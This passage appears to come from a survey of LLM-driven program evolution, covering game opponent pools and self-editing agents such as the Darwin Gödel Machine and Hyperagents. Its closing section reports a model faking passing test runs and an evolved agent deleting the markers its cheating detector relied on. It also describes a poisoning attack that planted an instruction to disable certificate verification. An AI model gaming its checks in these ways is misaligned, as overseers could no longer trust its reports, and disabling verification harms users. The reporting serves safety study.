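A model that adds a search to a Connect 4 program may be reproducing a published program from its training data. To test this, *OptiArena* repeated the runs from weak programs with the same rules but with the familiar names removed from the prompt and code. If the gains depended on recognising the game by name, the scores should have fallen.

Scores were 0.043 higher on average in the disguised games, with a 95% interval from 0.043 lower to 0.124 higher. Scores for Connect 4 and Hex hardly changed. Breakthrough scores were 0.139 lower in disguise, but the interval includes zero. Othello scores were 0.059 higher and 2048 scores 0.298 higher. There is no obvious reason why hiding the name of 2048 should help a model. Each condition was run only once, so an unusually good or bad run may explain much of the difference.

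The disguise was also limited. A model can probably recognise Connect 4 from a description of a grid in which pieces drop into columns and four in a row wins. It may not need to recognise the game, since alpha-beta search works in nearly any two-player board game. The results are evidence against the idea that models only recall methods they associate with familiar names, but they don't show that the models worked out their methods from the feedback. There was also no disguised test with competent programs.

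### Beating some opponents and losing to others

In Connect 4, five models raised the weak starting program's win rate against an opponent that looked only a limited number of moves ahead. Only two of the five rewritten programs also made a larger share of optimal moves. Two made the same share as before and one made a smaller share, so these three had become better at beating that opponent but not at Connect 4 in general.

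Such gains are possible because many games are non-transitive. Even if a player beats A and A beats C, the player may still lose to C. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose an agent evolves against two opponents. A always plays rock, and B plays rock 70% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 10%. A program that always plays paper beats A every time, and against B it wins 70% of throws and loses 10%. But it loses every throw to C, which always plays scissors.

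Replacing the old opponents with C doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would switch to rock, which loses to paper, and could keep cycling through the three choices without improving. But if the opponents include one player that always chooses rock, one that always chooses paper and one that always chooses scissors, no fixed choice beats more than one of them. A program that watches for patterns in the opponent's throws can beat all three. This is the main reason to keep old opponents when adding new ones.

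Non-transitivity also limits what the CodeClash ladders can show. A model has to beat only the next program on the ladder, so its final version might lose to programs that earlier versions beat. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A occur in Core War, one of the two ladder games.

A single average can hide this kind of weakness. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. In each of 20 rounds, the scaffold played all the existing programs against one another and calculated a mixture of them that none of them could beat on average. The model then wrote a program intended to beat that mixture, and the new program joined the others for the next round. The researchers tested the final mixture against 43 hand-written bots from old competitions.

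When Gemini wrote each program in one attempt, the average winning margin was 130 throws, but the most damaging bot won by 67. When Gemini saw the same kind of information and could revise losing programs, the average margin fell to 99 and the worst loss to 32. With AlphaEvolve, a much more extensive search, the average margin was 51 and the worst loss was 25. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the mixture over time, so new programs gain less from exploiting weak opponents and more from avoiding losses to strong ones. The worst losses varied considerably between runs, so the difference between 32 and 25 means little.

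A player can therefore generalise in two ways. It can beat most new opponents, which is more useful against a field of weak bots, or it can be hard for any new opponent to beat, which is more useful against a rival that can study the player and write a program to counter it.

### Changing the opponents in capture the flag

Most systems that evolve programs use the same opponents throughout, but some add their own successful programs to the pool of opponents. In 2025, Lv and colleagues added a new program once it won more than 60% of its games against the existing pool. In June 2026, Li and colleagues compared a growing pool with fixed opponents in maritime capture the flag, in which two teams of three each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own corner.

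The FAMOU system makes three changes to an ordinary evolution cycle. It adds each new best program, or champion, to the opponents that later versions must face. It also doubles the weight of the champion's hardest opponent. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest would go from 20% of the score to 40%, and the other four would drop to 15% each. Finally, it confirms promising programs with 20 games per opponent, because the usual three-game scores had almost no correlation with the results of longer tests.

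The comparison included two other systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which kept their opponents fixed. Each system ran three times with each of two base models, for 400 evolution cycles per run. The final programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents, five used during evolution and five held out.

| System | Base model | Win rate, familiar opponents | Win rate, held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
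| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve had the best record against familiar opponents but lost nearly two thirds of its games against new ones. A researcher who tested only against familiar opponents would have chosen the wrong system. FAMOU's lead of 27.5 points against new opponents is large compared with the variation between runs, although each system was run only three times.

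The results with Gemini are less clear. FAMOU again won the most games against held-out opponents, but its win rate fell by about 25 points between the two groups, while the other systems' rates fell by 19. Its held-out results also varied so much from run to run that its lead over ShinkaEvolve could be due to chance. The evidence that a changing pool reduces overfitting therefore comes mostly from one base model.

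Matches between the evolved programs also showed that rankings depend on the opponents. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve's programs had a lower average score than ShinkaEvolve's against the ten test opponents but did better when the two played each other.

### How much the new opponents contributed

FAMOU's advantage might come from any of its three changes, or from the extra computation that its longer tests and additional opponents required.

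Li and colleagues removed the changes one at a time in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each version by weighting win rate at 70% and margin of victory at 30%. The full system scored 0.521. It scored 0.450 without champions in the opponent pool and 0.424 without extra weight for the hardest opponent. Removing all three changes gave 0.432, slightly better than removing the extra weight alone.

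That odd ordering suggests the test was noisy. Each reduced version ran only once, and the three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 0.108, so gaps of 0.07 to 0.10 are too small to show that either change helped. The combined score also mixes familiar and held-out opponents, so it can't show which change helped against new ones.

The study doesn't show whether FAMOU can improve a strong program, because its descriptions of the starting point conflict. The main text lists four hand-written programs, which won about 85 to 100% of their games against the contest's built-in "hard" bot. The appendix prints a much simpler program, with no way to evade defenders, and describes it as the starting point for all the experiments. The evolved programs contained tactics that the listed starting programs lacked. One simulated each of 23 directions a second and a half ahead, a method adapted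 from robotics. As in the board games, the model seems to have improved the program partly by adding a known kind of search.

A FAMOU program also entered the 2026 competition for this game, finishing first in the round-robin with physical vehicles and third in simulation. Other teams wrote the opposing programs, so the placings show that the program could compete with unfamiliar opponents, including on real hardware. However, a program evolved against a fixed pool of opponents might also have done well.

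### Growing opponent pools in Core War

Core War provides better evidence about changing opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) first ran a separate search against each of 294 fixed opponents, all programs written by people. Each search had 1,000 steps in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote or edited a program.

Of the human-written programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program. But each evolved program was developed to beat one of these opponents, and on average it won or tied against only 27.9% of them.

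Kumar and colleagues then added an opponent in every round. The first round evolved a champion to beat one human-written program, the second evolved a program to face both that program and the first champion, and so on. Each round kept the best program for each of many styles of play, because the search worked worse when it kept only one program overall. They ran this process from 96 different starting opponents and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs.

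The champions beat or tied more of the human-written programs as the rounds went on. The best example printed in the paper beat or tied 84.5% of them. Champions from separate runs also performed more alike against these opponents in later rounds, although their code stayed just as different. This suggests that the runs produced similar general strategies, rather than strategies that each exploited the weaknesses of one run's opponents.

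Keeping up to ten past champions in the pool of opponents, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the programs by 77%. However, the programs became more general over the rounds even when they faced only the latest champion. Part of that improvement could come from longer search rather than changing opponents, since the experiments with a fixed opponent lasted only one round. Running the same number of rounds against a fixed opponent would separate the two effects.

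GPT-4.1 mini received no battle records in this experiment. It saw the program and an instruction to improve it, and the scaffold kept the versions that performed well. The gains therefore didn't depend on a model explaining its defeats, which supports the sceptical view that selection accounts for much of the improvement. They also suggest that better opponents can make selection more useful, even if the edits are poorly informed.

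### Opponents written by different models

An agent that fights only its own earlier programs may never face a strategy that its base model wouldn't generate. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested a remedy in Core War using newer models. They ran four searches in parallel. After each round, the searches exchanged champions, which served as opponents and as programs to edit further. In one condition the four searches used different base models, and in another they all used the same one. Each group of four had about the same total number of model calls as one model working alone.

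The table shows the highest share of held-out human-written programs that each model's champions beat or tied.

| Base model | Working alone | Exchanging with copies of itself | Exchanging with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

All four models did best when they exchanged champions with other models. Exchanging champions with copies of themselves helped two and hurt the other two. Donaghy and Rastogi conclude that the variety of models matters more than running searches in parallel.

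The individual gaps are weak evidence. The averages and their spreads are consistent with a held-out group of only about 20 programs and two to four runs in most conditions. Using each run's highest result also makes every figure somewhat too high, because the highest result partly reflects luck, as it does for the top Catan player. Because the searches could edit one another's champions, a weaker model such as Haiku may have gained by starting from Sonnet's programs. That would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't show that facing a wider range of opponents made Haiku better at finding strategies.

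### Catan with one opponent

The Catan experiments of June 2025 provide little evidence on strong starting programs or new opponents. AgentEvolver started from a blank file, which was even weaker than the weak starting programs in *OptiArena*, since those could play complete games. The programs it wrote mostly scored below the hand-written prompts in the main results, so the experiment hardly tested whether AgentEvolver could improve a competent player.

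The final tests also used AlphaBeta, the same opponent as in the evolution cycles. It is deterministic, according to Belle and colleagues, which makes it easier to exploit than an opponent that varies its play.

This is a minor concern for the June agents, because players that win at most one game in ten have evidently not found a way to exploit AlphaBeta. But the strategy behind their largest gain could depend on how AlphaBeta plays. With Claude 3.7, the evolved prompt earned an average of 1.6 points from the largest army, so it held that bonus in eight of ten games. If AlphaBeta seldom competes for the largest army, an opponent that bought more knights could take away much of the gain.

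Overfitting is a more serious concern for HexMachina, which wins 54% of its games against AlphaBeta. That margin is small enough that minor weaknesses in AlphaBeta could account for it, so HexMachina might do better or worse than AlphaBeta against other opponents.

A single experiment in Catanatron could test both questions. The agent could start with AlphaBeta's own code, so that an unedited program would win about half its games against AlphaBeta and only real improvements would raise the score. During evolution, it would play AlphaBeta, its own earlier champions and some of the simulator's other bots. The final test would use bots it had not played before, including some written by other language models, and would report the worst result as well as the average. AlphaBeta would play the same bots, because a new version that wins 60% of those games is no better against them than the original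 if the original also wins 60%.

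## Whether the process that makes the improvements also improves

Improving a Catan player, even until it beats AlphaBeta and a range of unfamiliar bots, does not make it better at writing its own successor. In the Catan experiments of June 2025, the Evolver rewrites the player but not its own instructions, so the tenth rewrite comes from the same base model with the same instructions as the first, though it starts from a different player and different game records. HexMachina's adapter comes closer to improving the process because it makes later edits easier, but HexMachina writes it before the work on strategy begins.

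An agent's improver is the part that studies the results and makes the changes. If an agent can edit its improver as well as its player, one good change may help it find the next, and the gains could compound. For gains to compound, the edited improver has to produce better changes than the old one when both start from the same player, and it has to get better quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

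An improver can get better without causing progress to accelerate. Suppose the first evolution cycle adds 4 percentage points to a player's win rate and, with a fixed improver, each later gain is 20% smaller than the one before because the easy changes are gone. The gains then total at most 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 points. If the improver also becomes 10% more effective in every cycle, each gain is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times the one before, and the limit rises to about 33 points. The gains grow from cycle to cycle only if the improver's effectiveness rises by more than 25% each time.

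### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model, because the value of a new tool depends on how the model happens to use it, so later systems test each change instead.

Yin, Wang and colleagues built one of the first agents that can change their own improvement procedure, described in *Gödel Agent* (2024). The agent reads its own code and variables from the computer's memory while running. It measures its performance on a task, writes replacement code into memory, and decides whether to repeat the process. The code it can replace includes the procedure for making changes, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out.

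Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison applied the idea to programming in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), usually called SICA. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the version with the best test results becomes the improver for the next round. One part of the improver studies the earlier versions and proposes a change, another part writes the code, and a separate step checks the result. Because the agent's task is programming, skills that help it solve coding tasks should also help it edit itself, whereas skill at Catan does not help an agent edit itself.

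### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

SICA always builds on its best version so far, which can lead to a dead end. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of earlier agents so that the search could return to any of them. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, and it could edit a file only by replacing the whole of it. Each cycle had four steps:

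1. The scaffold picks a parent from the archive at random, giving each agent a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n). Here α is the share of test tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
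3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, even if it is worse than its parent. The most promising agents in one of the two experiments went on to a further 140 tasks.

The weights favour agents that perform well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become a parent.

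After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view a few lines of a file at a time and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each task.

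### The same search with a fixed improver

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the first agent making every edit. This control kept the archive and the tests, but the agent making the edits could not improve. Two other versions changed how the search chose parents.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
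| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the fixed improver, the search still achieved about three fifths of the full gain on both tests. A better improver may account for the remaining 10 or 11 points, which on Polyglot is a difference of five tasks. Selection also inflated the full system's Polyglot score, since the same agent solved only 30.7% of the complete set. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues report only a single figure for each control.

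The budgets were also unequal. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of either main control cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. The fixed improver's gains did taper off early, but it is unknown whether they would have resumed with another $12,000.

The share of new agents that could still edit code measures the improver more directly. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% under the fixed improver. Out of 80 agents, that is 41 against 26, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Evolved agents apparently broke their own code less often, although an edit that leaves an agent working does not necessarily improve it.

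The method assumes that agents that are good at programming are also good at making improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that makes a weaker assumption. It rates an agent by the results of all its descendants, so a mediocre programmer can still be chosen as a parent if its descendants perform well.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its coding tools but not the instructions o1 followed to find the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its agent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction was little more than to modify any part of the code.

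Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers, and the second system reuses the first's archive and chooses parents by a similar rule. On Polyglot, the second system raised its score from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the first. Making the improver fully editable brought no visible advantage in programming, where the first system already worked well.

The researchers then ran it for 100 cycles on two other jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. The table shows median scores on unseen tests over five runs.

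| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable improver did significantly better than the fixed one on both jobs. However, the first agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format. In one training cycle, an agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so about half of the correct answers must have been acceptances. Any agent that uses the right format can therefore score about 0.5 by guessing. Much of the gap between 0 and 0.71 comes from learning to format an answer, which the fixed improver failed to do in most runs.

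The editable improver's lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant. An editable improver can apparently replace that human work, but there is little sign yet that it can do better.

### Moving an improver to a new job

A high score at the end of a run doesn't show whether the improver got better, because the task agent has changed as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved the evolved parts to a new job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each improver and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Its score was the gain of the best grader over the starting one:

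imp@50 = (best of 50 new task agents) − (starting task agent)

They tested the improver and the task agent separately, using parts from five earlier runs on papers and robots.

| Parts carried over | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
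| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that an improver can itself improve. Every evolved improver did far better than the original on a job it had never seen, and the task agents contributed almost nothing. The evolved improvers had added tools for their own use, including a record of scores across versions and a memory of which changes had worked. According to one memory entry, an earlier correction had gone too far and made the agent accept 94% of papers.

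But the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format. A fairer measure of skill would start from a grader that already uses the correct format, so that none of the gain could come from fixing it.

The evidence for compounding is much weaker. Earlier experience gave the improvers a faster start, but when they could keep editing themselves for 200 cycles, those with it reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. The system raised the accuracy of a strong grader written by people from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full set of problems. Progress levelled off within a few hundred cycles in all these settings, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

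A rule written by people for choosing parents also scored higher than the agents' rule. When the agents could rewrite this rule, they reinvented a standard formula that favours good options with few trials. Their average score over the two jobs was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

A run of 100 cycles on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for editing. The comparisons gave each version the same number of cycles but not the same amount of computation, and an evolved agent could make more model calls per cycle than the original.

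### Replacing tests with a model's judgement

Testing every new agent uses most of the resources in such searches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes a system called SIFT, in which a language model reads the code of two agents and picks the one it judges better. The model sees no test tasks or results. It compares each new agent with up to ten others, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for every agent, where agent i beats agent j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). The search can continue from a highly rated agent before its tests have finished.

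Ten such comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full set, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8%. The judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger and newer model than o3-mini, so some of the advantage may come from the judge's knowledge. The differences were smaller with an open Qwen model solving the tasks. SICA reached 25.1%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, and SIFT 31.1% or 32.0%, depending on the judge.

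Fu and colleagues compare their costs with the $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that figure is for SWE-bench. Testing a Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost only about $5, so testing 80 agents would have cost at most $400. SIFT's run cost up to $150, so it is cheaper, but by much less than the comparison with $22,000 implies.

The judge was most useful when the search scores were misleading. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two agents with the best search scores each solved 19 of 50 tasks, but over three complete tests they averaged 28.1% and 29.2%, no better than the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred had solved only 18 of the 50 but averaged 36.7%. The judge had read the code and found that the main new feature in one of the high scorers was switched off by default. There was only one search with this judge and one without, but the example shows how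 a model can add information missing from a noisy score. Comparing two finished programs may also be easier than working out why one of them lost a game.

SIFT makes the process more efficient and improves selection, but people designed those changes. The procedure for searching and judging stays the same during a run.

### Improving the code that trains models

An agent could also improve its successors by improving how models learn. Giving current agents this task goes beyond self-evolution, but it tests whether they can improve a process as well as what it produces.

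*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research projects with working code, eight of which trained a model. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to rewrite the code. The edited code then ran from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scored the resulting model. The original code went through the same procedure, so only the edits differed. Scores are on a common scale where 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the result of the original code and 1 is the best possible result.

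Six systems, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, made 290 attempts at different reasoning settings. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original code. About half of those scored between 0.095 and 0.1, too close to the original to show real damage, and 19 produced no usable model.

Of 263 submissions with changes that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only settings such as training length or learning rate, and so left out the central part of the task. The other 122 changed what or how the model learned, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of submissions that changed the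 learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

A few successes were large. In one project, a model learned to solve board puzzles by trial and error. Some agents generated many boards, computed the best moves and trained the model to copy them, and the model reached a perfect score. These agents improved a training process, but the benchmark measures only one round of improvement, and no agent inherited the improvement and used it to make a better one.

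### Whether fixed weights set a limit

One position is that rewriting must run out of useful changes while the weights stay fixed. The base model proposes every edit, so the agent can't try an idea that the model would never produce. The levelling off in the hyperagent experiments fits this view, as do the small gains when the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent was moved to stronger models. Its score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of what the scaffold had added for o3-mini was apparently unnecessary for the stronger models.

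Results on SWE-bench show that a poor scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, but they don't establish the opposing position, that better scaffolds keep getting more out of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, even though the search that produced it had used an older model. But the original scaffold was so crude that a strong model could hardly show its ability, and any competent programmer would have improved its editing tool.

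Evidence from games weakens the argument for a strict limit. A program can outplay the model that wrote it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs did in one-player games. The model also doesn't have to recognise a good idea if the evaluator can identify it by testing. In Core War, the scaffold kept the versions that won. With unlimited attempts, even a weak model might eventually write an excellent game-playing program.

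Each attempt costs money, and the model's fixed weights determine how often a proposed edit is useful. As programs improve, useful edits become rarer and smaller, and detecting them takes more games. The available results are consistent with progress slowing because each further gain costs more. A stronger base model can then restart progress, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from a better improvement process and how much from the newer model.

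### From coding to games

None of these studies tests a self-editing agent on a strategy game. Coding is the easiest case, because the agent practises the skill it needs to edit itself. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with poetry, where an agent that learns to write better poems has not learned to edit its own code. Catan is like poetry in this respect. Choosing parents by their win rate would select good players, but they would also be good at improving themselves only by luck.

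Some of the gains should still carry over when the player is a program. An agent with better editing tools would lose fewer cycles to errors than AgentEvolver did. A record of scores and past changes would also help with the untested edits and abandoned files that were common in CodeClash. The hyperagents developed such records without being told to, and the records remained useful when the task changed.

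These tests have no close equivalent to the harder parts of a game, such as telling bad luck from bad strategy. An agent that recorded lucky wins as lessons in its memory would make worse edits later. The transfer from papers to mathematics is encouraging, but both tasks involve judging a text and giving a short answer, so they are much closer to each other than either is to Catan.

### Gaming the evaluator and losing safeguards

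An improver that can edit more of its own system also has more ways to raise its score without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes made up a test run with passing results. To detect these made-up runs, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the record of every real tool call, and checked whether the model's own text imitated them.

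One evolved agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found nothing, although the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, but a search that kept only the highest score would have selected the agent that cheated. The code for the check was hidden from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

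Fu and colleagues' system proposed longer time limits and more retries for the tests, so they blocked these changes by restricting which files an agent could edit. The hyperagents likewise could not change their evaluator or test tasks. Such limits are necessary, but they mean that people still control a crucial part of the improvement process. The limits also don't stop an agent from exploiting a weak test that it cannot edit, as the program that scheduled three of 300 transactions did.

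A search can also remove safe behaviour that its tests don't measure. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents from their main coding experiments, but warned that repeated edits could amplify such behaviour. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) shows how this can happen when someone tampers with the tests. The researchers ran SICA with a Qwen model on coding tasks designed to reward an unsafe shortcut. In one successful attack, the improver added an instruction to switch off certificate verification, the check that a program is connected to the genuine site, in tasks involving local servers. That may be harmless on a private test server, but on the open internet it would let an attacker impersonate the site. The instruction passed SICA's review, and the attack was designed to carry over to ordinary tasks outside the tampered tests.
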